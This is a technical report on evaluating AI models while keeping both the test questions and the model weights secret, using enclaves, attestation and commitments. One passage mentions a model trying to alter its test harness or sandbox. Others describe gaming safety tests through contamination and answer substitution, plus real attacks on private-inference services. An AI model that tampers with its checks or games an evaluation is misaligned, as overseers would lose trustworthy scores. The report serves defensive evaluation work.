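# Confidential and cryptographically verifiable evaluation of AI models on secret test sets

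## Why secret test questions and secret models conflict

Confidential evaluation is the testing of an AI model while both the test questions and the model stay secret. The evaluator, which owns the questions, wants a trustworthy score without showing the questions to anyone. The developer, which owns the model, also wants the score but will not let anyone copy the model. Most work on the problem concerns large language models, programs that read a text and continue it one token (roughly a short word or part of one) at a time. A model's weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training, hold what it has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model.

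Secret questions and secret models conflict because some computer must hold the question and the weights at the same time to produce an answer, and the operator of an ordinary computer can read whatever it holds. A developer who runs the test can therefore read the questions, and an evaluator who runs it can copy the weights. High-stakes outside testing has always involved this trade-off, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's account of testing a Gemini model with outside evaluators. Engineers have three ways around it: enclaves, which are parts of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that the machine's operator can't read it; computation on data that stays encrypted or split between parties; and zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the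 model.

### What evaluators fear

The main fear is contamination, in which test questions or close variants end up in a model's training text and raise its score without improving the skill the score should measure. This often happens by accident because developers train on text from across the web.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, looked for traces of leakage in 31 models. They had ChatGPT paraphrase problems from two public mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and measured how much better each model predicted the original wording than the paraphrase. A model predicts text more accurately after training on it. Both benchmarks are divided into practice problems, which developers may train on, and test problems, which are reserved for evaluation. About half of the models showed signs of training on the practice problems, which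 is legitimate if the developer documents it. They found fewer traces of the test problems. Qwen-1.8B, a small model from Alibaba, exactly completed every sampled run of five tokens in 223 GSM8K practice problems, 67 MATH practice problems and 25 MATH test problems. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the Gemini tests, cites the study as finding leakage in roughly half of the models, which is true only if leakage includes training on the practice problems. The method can also miss real leaks. Aquila2-34B, whose developer had accidentally trained it on the whole GSM8K test set, had few exact matches because it produced a different phrase where the benchmark has a marker before each answer.

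Detection of this kind cannot show how many points a leak adds to a score. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measures this in dozens of models trained from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million weights and between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test set mixed into their training text. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to 10 copies and rose to the ceiling at around 100. When the problems were reworded with the same numbers, or given new numbers with the same wording, scores fell to 0.04% or less, no better than those of models that had never trained on the test, because the models had memorised solutions and learned no mathematics that carried over.

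These figures may not carry over to commercial models. The authors used 20 tokens of training text per weight, so 100 copies of a test set of 1.4 million tokens made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and about a fifth of the smallest model's. An accidental leak would rarely make up so large a share, and adding more fresh text weakened the effect. The models were also too weak to solve MATH problems without having memorized them. The experiment therefore shows how much memorization alone can raise a score, but gives little idea of how much a leak would help a model that can already solve most of the problems.

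Much larger models do memorise test material, though. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a probe of a benchmark of 500 software repairs drawn from public code. OpenAI gave its GPT-5 model up to 15 turns per task to get details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three reproduced the original human fix or verbatim details of the task text for some tasks, and the Gemini model did so for one task given only its identification number. OpenAI did not estimate how much this raised scores, but it stopped reporting them. It also stopped because of a problem that secrecy would not have fixed. Of the 138 tasks it audited, 59.4% had serious faults, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions.

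How much contamination matters depends on how the score is used. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reanalyses question-by-question results on four benchmarks, including those of 74 versions of Llama-2-7b that researchers had deliberately contaminated in known ways. Contamination was largely uniform across models, so it raised scores but seldom changed the ranking. It therefore matters less to a buyer who only wants to know which model is best than to a government that wants to know whether a model crosses a fixed threshold. On a safety test, contamination can make a model look safer than it is, because a developer that has the prompts can train its model to refuse exactly those prompts.

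A developer can also benefit without having the exact test questions. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers, and developers with many models there collect a large share of the users' prompts. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, and its win rate on a test set of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena votes reward a way of answering that, unlike a memorised MATH solution, transfers to new prompts.

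Some questions are also dangerous in themselves. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may contain material with national-security value. An evaluator would keep such a test secret even if no developer ever trained on it.

### What developers fear

Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that the weights of the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and a thief can avoid that expense by copying a file. Governments and developers also treat weights as a security matter, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers also seldom publish the architecture, the training methods or the way they sample answers, and an evaluator can infer some of this from ordinary-looking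 outputs. For example, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the probabilities a model assigns to its next token can reveal the width of its internal layers.

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict using sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner requires from the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if P_M overlaps with R_E or P_E overlaps with R_M. If both pairs overlap, the parties have a "mutual privacy problem".

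The conflict is easier to resolve than it looks, because both parties want the benchmark score and neither needs to see the other's input to use it. The score is a function of the weights, the questions and the marking rule, so computing it requires inputs from both parties.

### Who takes the risk today

Outside evaluators mostly test a model by sending prompts through the developer's interface over the internet and reading the answers. The developer receives every question in plain text, so the evaluator has to rely on the developer's promises about how it will handle them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories not to store or analyse an evaluator's test runs without permission, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of eight developers. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai told the institute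 that they neither log nor retain such traffic. Anthropic described settings that retain no data, and OpenAI offered them on request where technically feasible. The institute found no mention of external testing from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Evaluators cannot check any of these assurances from outside.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests models on abstract puzzles, requires every provider it tests to agree to retain no data. It concedes that "limited leakage over time" remains possible, and for that reason calls the questions it sends out "semi-private". It replaces the benchmark roughly once a year and watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of exposure. The semi-private set in ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize also has a separate private set, which it never sends to a commercial interface and runs without internet access.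 Models that developers offer only online therefore cannot be tested on the set best protected from leaks.

In 2026, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users of the model to let the company keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. ARC Prize's *Results* do include scores for a later model in the same family, Claude Fable 5.2, dated 9 November 2026.

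If the developer gives the evaluator the model's weights, the test questions can stay secret, but the developer risks a leak of the weights. Open-weight models don't carry this risk because anyone may download them, and the evaluator runs the test on its own machines. Developers rarely hand over the weights of proprietary models. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received frontier weights in order to protect a benchmark, and they observe that deep access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees.

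The test can also take place on the developer's premises, with the questions on the developer's machine and the evaluator's staff in the room. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use for visiting auditors, including review rooms, escorts, screened personnel, expiring accounts and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. Both sides carry some risk, because the visitors may learn things about the model and the machine's administrator may read the questions from its memory after they leave. The arrangement also takes staff time on both sides, which is scarce when an evaluator may have only days. Two of the outside groups that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release had less than a week.

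### Five properties of a good solution

A scheme that removed the need for these promises would have five properties.

1. Question secrecy: neither the developer nor anyone who operates the machines learns the questions or the answer key.
2. Weight secrecy: neither the evaluator nor anyone who operates the machines learns the weights.
3. Correctness: the score is the number that the agreed marking rule gives for the answers the model really produced.
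4. Model identity: the score belongs to one model, fixed in advance, which other people can recognise later.
5. No extra leakage: the parties learn the agreed result, perhaps a single percentage, and nothing else.

Question secrecy and weight secrecy concern what people can see while the test runs. The last property concerns the test's final output, which can reveal a secret even if the computation was perfectly sealed.

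| Arrangement | Question secrecy | Weight secrecy | Correctness | Model identity | No extra leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface, promise not to log | By promise | Yes | Yes, if the evaluator marks the answers | By promise | No: the evaluator keeps every answer |
| Weights handed over | Yes | By promise | Yes | For that copy only | No: the evaluator holds everything |
| Developer's premises | Depends on the safeguards | Depends on the safeguards | Depends on who controls the machine | By promise | Depends on the safeguards |

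A correct score does not establish which model was tested. Chatbot Arena can count its votes correctly and still publish a score for a model that nobody can use. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4, and found no guarantee that a ranked version matched the publicly available one. A single test run can also combine answers from two models. Anthropic's filters refused some prompts sent to Claude Fable 5, and an evaluator could have a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer those instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing firm Vals AI recorded 93.18% with the substitute answers and 55.56% with every refusal marked as a failure. Both scores are correct, but only the second measures Fable 5 without another model's answers.

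A scheme can also provide secrecy without correctness. If both parties put their secrets into a sealed machine that prints a percentage, nothing leaks, but nobody has any reason to believe the percentage. A scheme can even have the first four properties and lack the last. For example, if the agreed output includes next-token probabilities, the evaluator can use them to work out part of the model's architecture, even though nobody tampered with the computation.

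### The cryptographic terms

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects data well on a disk or while it travels through a network. During a test, however, an ordinary processor has to unscramble the data before computing on it, and the operator can read it at that point.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, typically 256 bits regardless of the file's size, that anyone with the file can compute. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can find two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a weights file, and an evaluator who later receives a file can check that it is identical.

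A digital signature shows who vouched for a piece of data. Only the signer's private key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. Enclaves use signatures from keys inside the chip to show a distant party what software a machine has loaded, a procedure called remote attestation.

A commitment fixes a secret in advance without revealing it. The maker usually joins the secret m to a long random number r and publishes the hash c = H(r, m). To open the commitment, the maker reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute c. The commitment is hiding because an observer can learn nothing useful about m from c, and binding because the maker cannot later find a different secret that fits the same c. Without r, an observer could uncover the answer to a four-option multiple-choice question by hashing each option and seeing which one matched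 c.

Commitments let the evaluator fix the questions before the developer finishes the model, and let the developer fix the weights before anyone asks a question. Neither can then change anything undetected. But a commitment to a model's weights doesn't show that the model produced the reported score. A developer can commit to one model, run another, and report the second model's score as the first's. Preventing this requires tying the commitment to the computation that took place, through either attestation or a proof of inference, which is a cryptographic proof that a given output came from running the committed model on a given input.

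Cryptographers also state what kind of misbehaviour they expect from the parties. A semi-honest party follows the agreed steps but tries to learn whatever it can from the data it handles. A malicious party may break the steps as well. A developer is semi-honest if it answers every question with the right model but keeps a copy of the prompts, and malicious if it secretly sends the test to a stronger model. Most accidental contamination belongs with the semi-honest case, since nobody cheats and the prompts sit in a log until a later training run picks them up. A promise not to log protects against neither kind of party. Defences against malicious parties generally need more computation.

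### A running example

The cost comparisons below use one example test, made up of an evaluator's 1,000 secret questions. Each question and the model's answer together take 1,000 tokens, so the test totals one million tokens. The MATH test set is of similar size, with 5,000 problems and solutions totaling 1.4 million tokens. With 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points.

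The test questions are much smaller than the model. One million tokens of English take up about four megabytes, no more than a photograph, while a model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. The questions are therefore easy to send to wherever the weights are, but a leaked question set is also small enough to pass unnoticed in ordinary network traffic. The computation is the slow part. A model can process a question in one pass through its weights but needs a further pass for every token of its answer, so a technique that makes each pass a thousand times slower makes the whole test roughly a thousand times slower.

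## How an enclave keeps data private and shows what software it runs

An enclave protects data while a processor computes on it, when the data would normally have to be decrypted. Most enclaves that run AI models today are confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others under the control of a program called a hypervisor. Whoever runs the hypervisor can normally read everything inside the virtual machine, but in a confidential virtual machine the processor blocks that access. Intel calls this feature TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.

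Older enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, had little memory and needed specially written software, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave. A confidential virtual machine runs ordinary software, including a whole operating system, so engineers can move an existing model server into one with few changes, but users have to trust much more software.

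### Keys and encrypted memory

Intel and AMD burn unique secret numbers into each chip during manufacturing. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. An attacker who obtained these secrets could sign false reports that pass every check. *Security Model*, a description by the Canadian AI company Cohere of its enclave service, lists attacks that need deep physical access to the hardware as a remaining risk.

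The chip also creates a temporary key for encrypting memory each time an enclave starts, and destroys it when the enclave stops. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how circuits in the processor encrypt data before storing it in memory and decrypt it only when a computation needs it. An administrator who copies the enclave's memory therefore gets only encrypted data. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory.

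The operator can still stop or restart the machine and can see when data arrives, how much arrives and which model is in use. If the evaluator in the running example sent its 1,000 questions one at a time, the operator could count them and estimate the length of each. Sending them as a single encrypted file would hide both.

### From measurement to signed report

Encrypted memory does not protect the test questions if the software inside the enclave copies them to the developer. Before sending anything, the evaluator therefore needs evidence of what that software is, which remote attestation provides.

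1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control to it. The layers run from the firmware through the core of the operating system and its startup program to the container runtime, which launches packaged applications, and finally the application itself. In simplified form, each hash goes into a running value, h_k = H(h_{k−1}, H(L_k)), where L_k is layer number k. The final value, h, is the measurement, and it depends on every layer.
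2. The enclave generates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private one in its encrypted memory.
3. The evaluator sends a nonce, n, which is a random number it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the measurement, the nonce and the enclave's temporary public key together, which gives the report σ = Sign(h, n, pk).
5. The evaluator checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificate, that the nonce is the one it just sent, and that the measurement equals the value it expected. It can also reject a chip whose firmware is older than some version.
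6. If every check passes, the evaluator encrypts the questions so that only the holder of the enclave's private key can read them, and sends them. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe a shorter report with only the hash of the code and the nonce. The nonce prevents replay, in which an operator saves a good report, restarts the machine with altered software and shows the old report to the next evaluator.

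Trask and colleagues' design includes a public key in the signed report. Without it, an operator could keep a genuine enclave running just to answer challenges and connect the evaluator to an ordinary computer instead. The signature, nonce and measurement would all be correct, but the operator could read the questions. The key prevents this because the evaluator uses it to encrypt the questions, and the ordinary computer doesn't have the private key needed to decrypt them.

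The answers need the same protection on the way back. Venice resells private inference, which is access to models that run inside enclaves. It encrypts each answer to a key sent in an unencrypted header, and Venice's own server rewrites that header on every request. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that an insider could therefore substitute another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the code since March, including Miller's own, had missed the flaw.

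The developer runs the same checks before releasing the weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI company Anthropic, describes a design in which the developer stores the weights in encrypted form and leaves the decryption key with a key management service. The enclave sends this service its signed report. The service checks the report, encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's temporary public key and sends it back. The 140-gigabyte file in the running example can stay in ordinary cloud storage because only a short key has to go through attestation.

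The safety of the weights now depends on who controls the key service. Running it in the developer's cloud account is most convenient, but an intruder who takes over that account can edit the access policy and grant themselves the key. Running it on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer then has to write its own attestation checks, which are easy to get wrong. The key can also be generated inside the enclave and never leave it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a RAND security guide in effect requires this for models whose theft would be most dangerous.

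Some parties rely on others to check an enclave's attestation report. Cohere's encrypted service uses Intel Trust Authority, an Intel service that checks the evidence and confirms that the key belongs to the enclave, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. Trask and colleagues argue that each participant should do its own verification instead of trusting anyone else's. Their tests of a Gemini model did not meet this standard, because Google's services signed and verified the report, and Google also owned the model and ran the cloud.

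### Why a hash needs a reproducible build

A measurement is a hash, and by itself it shows only that a machine loaded some fixed software. To learn what that software does, the evaluator has to match the hash to source code that someone has read. But compiling the same source code twice often gives files that differ slightly, for instance in an embedded date, and so have unrelated hashes. A reproducible build removes such differences, so anyone who compiles the published source gets exactly the same file and therefore the same measurement.

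The parties do not trust one another, so they need a way to check how the enclave program was built. If the developer compiles it, the evaluator can't be sure that the developer hasn't added a function that copies out the questions, even if the published source code is clean. An intruder on the build machine could also add one without the developer knowing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk showing that tools for building SGX enclaves were delivered over an unencrypted connection, where anyone with enough access to the network could have inserted malware. Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the enclave image. Where this isn't possible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or use a program that an outside group has built and vouched for.

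Only one person needs to rebuild the software and publish a mismatch to expose a swapped version, because every honest rebuild gives the same hash. Someone also has to read the code. Volunteers do most of this checking. Miller reports that dstack, the software underneath several private-inference services, had one professional audit in 2025, and that the rest of those services' software has had none.

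The trusted computing base is all the software and hardware that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. In a confidential virtual machine, it includes every measured layer, and a flaw in any of them can undo the protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise starting from an empty container image and adding only the libraries the program needs.

Outsiders cannot inspect or rebuild part of the base, because the processor's microcode and the firmware of its security processor are closed source. Trask and colleagues accept this because the company that wrote this code also signs the attestation reports, so users must trust it anyway. They add that this layer is the same for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot alter it for one victim. That argument addresses the risk from the operator well, but not the risk from a dishonest or compromised manufacturer. Their Gemini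 tests had another gap, in the operating system, Google's Confidential Space. Google publishes its source and expected hashes, but outsiders can't reproduce the builds because private signing keys are among the inputs. The evaluator had to rely on Google, and on the outside parties who validate its build process, for assurance that the hash matched the source.

### What happens after launch

Ordinary measurement records what the machine loaded, not later changes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) defines the measurement as a hash of the enclave's initial code and configuration. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave with a remote login service and no firewall. An administrator could wait until the evaluator has checked the signed hash, then log in and change the code. The hash would still be genuine, but the enclave would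 no longer be running the software it describes.

The remedy is to load an operating system with remote login, keyboard and screen disabled, and applications that can send out only the messages the parties have agreed on. If the evaluator has read this software and the enclave's measurement matches it, the evaluator can reason about what the enclave will do later. Those conclusions may be wrong if the evaluator misread the code.

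A break-in at NEAR AI, which sells private inference, shows how an enclave's protection can fail even when the hardware works as intended. NEAR served models with SGLang, an open-source program whose route for updating weights can run code contained in incoming data. Administrators are supposed to put a password on that route, but NEAR had not set one. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker got past NEAR's own proxy through a separate bug, reached one of the control routes and ran malicious code, according to Miller. A measurement taken at launch would have matched before and after the attack, because the flawed SGLang was the software NEAR meant to load. teemoon, a company that publishes reviews of NEAR's software, had flagged the missing password in August but missed both steps the attacker used.

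Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also catch a model that tries to alter its test harness or sandbox, because the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. Ordinary measurement would not do this, for the same reason it misses the administrator who logs in late. The enclave would need additional software that keeps measuring during the test and stops the machine when something changes.

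The measurement also leaves out anything loaded after launch, which normally includes the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic enclave program that can load many models, so the same hash would cover a strong model and a weak one. To tie a score to one model, the program must hash the weights as it loads them and put that hash in a signed record. Bicakci's design for grant reviews does this for both the model and the scoring rubric.

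### Bringing a GPU inside the boundary

Large models run on GPUs, separate processors that do arithmetic on many numbers at once. Memory encryption in an Intel or AMD chip covers only the main processor's memory, so without further protection, an enclave would have to send the questions and the weights to the GPU unencrypted.

NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have built-in enclave functions. Such a GPU can sign a report about itself, and it turns off its debugging functions and performance counters while it works, since an operator could use them to spy on the computation. The usual arrangement has two enclaves, one on the main processor and one on the GPU. The processor's enclave decrypts the questions and weights it receives, re-encrypts them with a key it shares with the GPU, and places them in a shared buffer. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it into its own private memory.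 Answers go back the same way. The evaluator must check reports on both chips and trust NVIDIA as well as Intel or AMD. The Gemini tests used this arrangement, with Intel TDX and an H100.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a version in which only the GPU decrypts data. The main processor passes along data it can't read, so its software is not part of the trusted computing base.

GPUs without enclave functions can be attached to a processor's enclave, with hardware rules that let only the enclave communicate with the GPU. Data then crosses between the two chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this setup is not completely secure.

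### What the protection costs

Arithmetic inside the GPU can run at close to its normal speed, because the data there is unencrypted. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting and decrypting the traffic between the processor and the GPU. If the GPU needs c milliseconds for one pass through the model and the encrypted transfers add e milliseconds, the slowdown is e/c. With e at 0.2 milliseconds, a small model with a 2-millisecond pass slows by 10%, and a larger one with a 20-millisecond pass slows by 1%. Processing many questions together also reduces the slowdown, because each transfer then goes with more computation.

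Trask and colleagues put the overhead at less than 5%, a figure from a 2023 NVIDIA post about its own product. Hazy Research, a Stanford group, measured the overhead independently in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), using a private chat system it built on one type of GPU, the H100. The system added less than 1% to the response time with Qwen-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, and inputs of about 8,000 tokens. These conditions are favourable because a large model and long inputs both give the GPU more work per transfer. The group calls its code a research prototype.

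Overhead was higher in a Google Cloud test that used no GPU. Google trained a model on Intel processors alone and measured a speedup over an older machine of 4.54-fold without TDX and 4.14-fold with it, so training took about 10% longer with TDX. A processor doing all the arithmetic has to fetch weights from encrypted memory throughout the run, whereas a GPU keeps them in its private memory.

If the running example took an hour without protection, these figures would add the following.

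| Source of the figure | What ran | Slowdown | Added to a one-hour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's 2023 post, cited by Trask and colleagues | H100 GPU | Under 5% | Under 3 minutes |
| Hazy Research | Qwen-32B on an H100, inputs of about 8,000 tokens | Under 1% | Under 36 seconds |
| Google Cloud | Training on Intel processors, no GPU | About 10% | About 6 minutes |

Even the worst of these would not affect whether an evaluator runs a test. The weights also have to be loaded once, which would take 35 seconds for 140 gigabytes at an assumed four gigabytes per second through the encrypted buffer.

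The number of GPUs is a bigger problem for this estimate. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Qwen-32B fits on one at two bytes per weight, but the 70-billion-weight model in the running example needs at least two just to hold its weights. GPUs that share a model exchange intermediate results on every pass, and these are far larger than the tokens going in and out. Encrypting that traffic could make the slowdown much larger than on a single GPU, but without encryption anyone who can tap the link can read the data. Neither the NVIDIA figure nor Hazy Research's result shows how much a model split over many GPUs would slow down.

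### Enclaves for frontier models

Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which requires 25 H100s just for storage. A developer can store each weight in fewer bytes, but a frontier model would still need an enclave that spans many GPUs and, in most data centres, several machines.

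The published designs do not yet go that far. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between GPUs out of scope and treat the accelerator as a single device. Trask and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, on one H100 and name encrypted clusters of many machines as the next milestone. Enclaves with a few GPUs do seem to exist. One of NEAR AI's public configuration files, which Miller links to, has "TP4" in its name, which normally means a model split over four GPUs.

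Several large companies already run private inference for the public. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests from Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its devices, and *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on open-source private inference, rates it the most advanced design. Meta's *Private Processing technical whitepaper* describes an enclave system that lets WhatsApp users have AI summarise their messages without Meta reading them. Google has Private AI Compute, but *OpenPcc* finds its privacy claims hard to verify because Google has released neither the source code nor a compiled program. These services show that enclaves can handle large numbers of small requests. They are weaker evidence that enclaves can run the largest models, since a company can serve millions of people from many separate enclaves that each hold a modest model.

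On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of business customers was testing Private Inference, which keeps prompts and answers encrypted inside what the company calls attested confidential environments, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal reports that the service covers OpenAI's most powerful models. If so, OpenAI has enclaves that span enough GPUs for a frontier model, but it has not said how many GPUs they use or how much they slow the model. The product is in alpha, and OpenAI says it is still adding confidential computing capacity for a wider release.

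OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an earlier offer, in which a system looks for patterns of misuse across a customer's requests. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or, in an option still in development, on OpenAI's under keys that the customer holds. OpenAI's staff receive only a limited warning signal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a similar arrangement, with the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 without Anthropic keeping their data. ARC Prize asks the providers it tests for the same commitment. These arrangements give customers control over stored data, but they do not hide a question from the machine that answers it.

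Anthropic's progress on enclaves is harder to judge. *OpenPcc* describes Anthropic's 2025 design paper as a high-level overview with no implementation that others could deploy. In October 2026 Anthropic bought Opaque Systems, whose technology uses hardware to protect data while AI systems work on it (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*).

In December, Amazon and Anthropic began offering Claude models on computers inside customers' own data centres, including the larger Opus models and, in some regions, Fable. Amazon promises "zero operator access" through its Nitro hardware (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*). This puts frontier models on protected machines outside Anthropic's control. For a secret test, the evaluator would need, beyond Amazon's promise, a signed measurement covering every machine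 that holds part of the model, and source code that reproduces that measurement.

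## Running a benchmark inside an enclave

An enclave can protect the questions and the weights in one place, but the evaluator and the developer still need a procedure that produces a score there and leaves a record outsiders can check. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed one in *Attestable Audits* and tried it on a small model. It involves four parties: the developer, the evaluator, a regulator who agrees on the test with the evaluator beforehand, and a user who later talks to the model. The procedure hides the test code and the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator.

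### The protocol, message by message

The protocol runs three programs, each in its own enclave, which shuts down when the program finishes. The first, which is optional, prepares the model. An enclave may not have enough memory for the full model, M, so the developer may want to test a quantised copy, M_q, which stores each weight in fewer bits.

The enclave starts, generates a key pair and publishes an attestation report containing the public key. The developer checks the report, encrypts the model M with a fresh secret key, wraps that key so that only the enclave can unwrap it, and uploads the encrypted model and the wrapped key. The enclave decrypts M, quantises it to produce M_q, hashes both models and signs the two hashes together. It then returns M_q to the developer in encrypted form and publishes the signed pair of hashes. Outsiders can now accept a model with M_q's hash as a compressed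 version of the model with M's hash, without seeing either file.

The second program runs the test.

1. A new enclave starts, generates its own keys and publishes a report containing the public key.
2. The developer checks the report and uploads M_q, encrypted for this enclave.
3. The evaluator checks the same report and uploads the test code and the questions, encrypted under a different key.
4. The enclave decrypts both uploads and runs the test code against the model in a sandbox, which keeps either side's code from interfering with the enclave's own program.
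5. The test code outputs a single aggregated result, R.
6. The enclave hashes the model and the test, and signs a record that ties those hashes to R.
7. It publishes R and the record in a transparency log, a public list of such records, and shuts down.

The published pseudocode differs from this description in several places. It leaves R out of the signed data, so anyone between the enclave and the log could change a score of 51% to 91% and every signature would still be valid. The preparation step encrypts the quantised model with the wrapped key, which has already been sent over the network in the open, instead of the secret key that the text specifies. The test program unwraps the developer's key a second time instead of the evaluator's, so the enclave could not decrypt the test code or the questions. These all look like misprints. A programmer would soon notice the third, because the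 test would fail, but could easily miss the other two, which leave the score and the model unprotected. Schnabl and colleagues also leave out replay prevention, which a real system would need.

The third program serves the model to users. Before it accepts a prompt, the enclave downloads the earlier records from the log and includes them in its own attestation report, so the user can see which model and which score to expect. The developer uploads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash does not match the records. The user then sends an encrypted prompt, p, and receives an answer, x, with a signed record that covers the model's hash, p, x and R. This would show whether a model ranked on Chatbot Arena is the one the public uses. It also gives the user evidence to take to a regulator if a model with a good safety score produces something harmful.

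The guarantee is weaker if the developer tests the compressed model M_q but serves M. The records then prove that M_q earned the score and that M_q came from M, but the user has to assume that M would score about the same. That assumption is risky in a test for dangerous abilities, because compression usually makes a model slightly less capable. M_q could stay below a danger threshold that M crosses.

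All three programs also depend on the manufacturer of the enclave hardware. The parties can run the test on several manufacturers' enclaves and let each reader decide whose signature to trust. This makes the score harder to forge, but it gives thieves more chances, since one compromised enclave is enough to leak the weights and the questions.

### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, in an Amazon Nitro enclave. Nitro enclaves have no GPU, so the model ran on a CPU, and the team reduced it to four bits per weight to save memory. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (news summaries) and ToxicChat (attempts to draw out toxic replies). They repeated the tests on ordinary machines and on a rented GPU.

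| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary machine, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary machine, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| L40S GPU, 16 bits per weight | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave did not visibly change the score. The same compressed model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on ordinary machines, a spread the team attributes to random sampling of answers. The 16-bit model on the GPU did better, partly because the compressed model often gave answers that the marking code could not read. Excluding those answers, the compressed model scored 57.4% in the enclave.

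At 1.84 tokens a second, the one million tokens of the running example would take 6.3 days and cost $58. The GPU would finish in about 82 minutes for $1.20. These figures understate the enclave's time and cost, because the example's 70-billion-weight model needs nearly nine times as much arithmetic per token as the model that was timed. At the same arithmetic speed, the test would take about eight weeks. The weights alone would fill 35 gigabytes at four bits each, more than the memory of the machine that hosted the enclave.

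The enclave costs $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 cost of GPU inference. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the GPU with the ordinary four-core machine, which costs $2.61.

Very little of that factor of 48 comes from encrypting memory. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10% slower than the ordinary machine. It cost 2.2 times as much mainly because a Nitro enclave takes its cores from a larger machine, which the customer also pays for. The remaining factor of 21.7 comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU.

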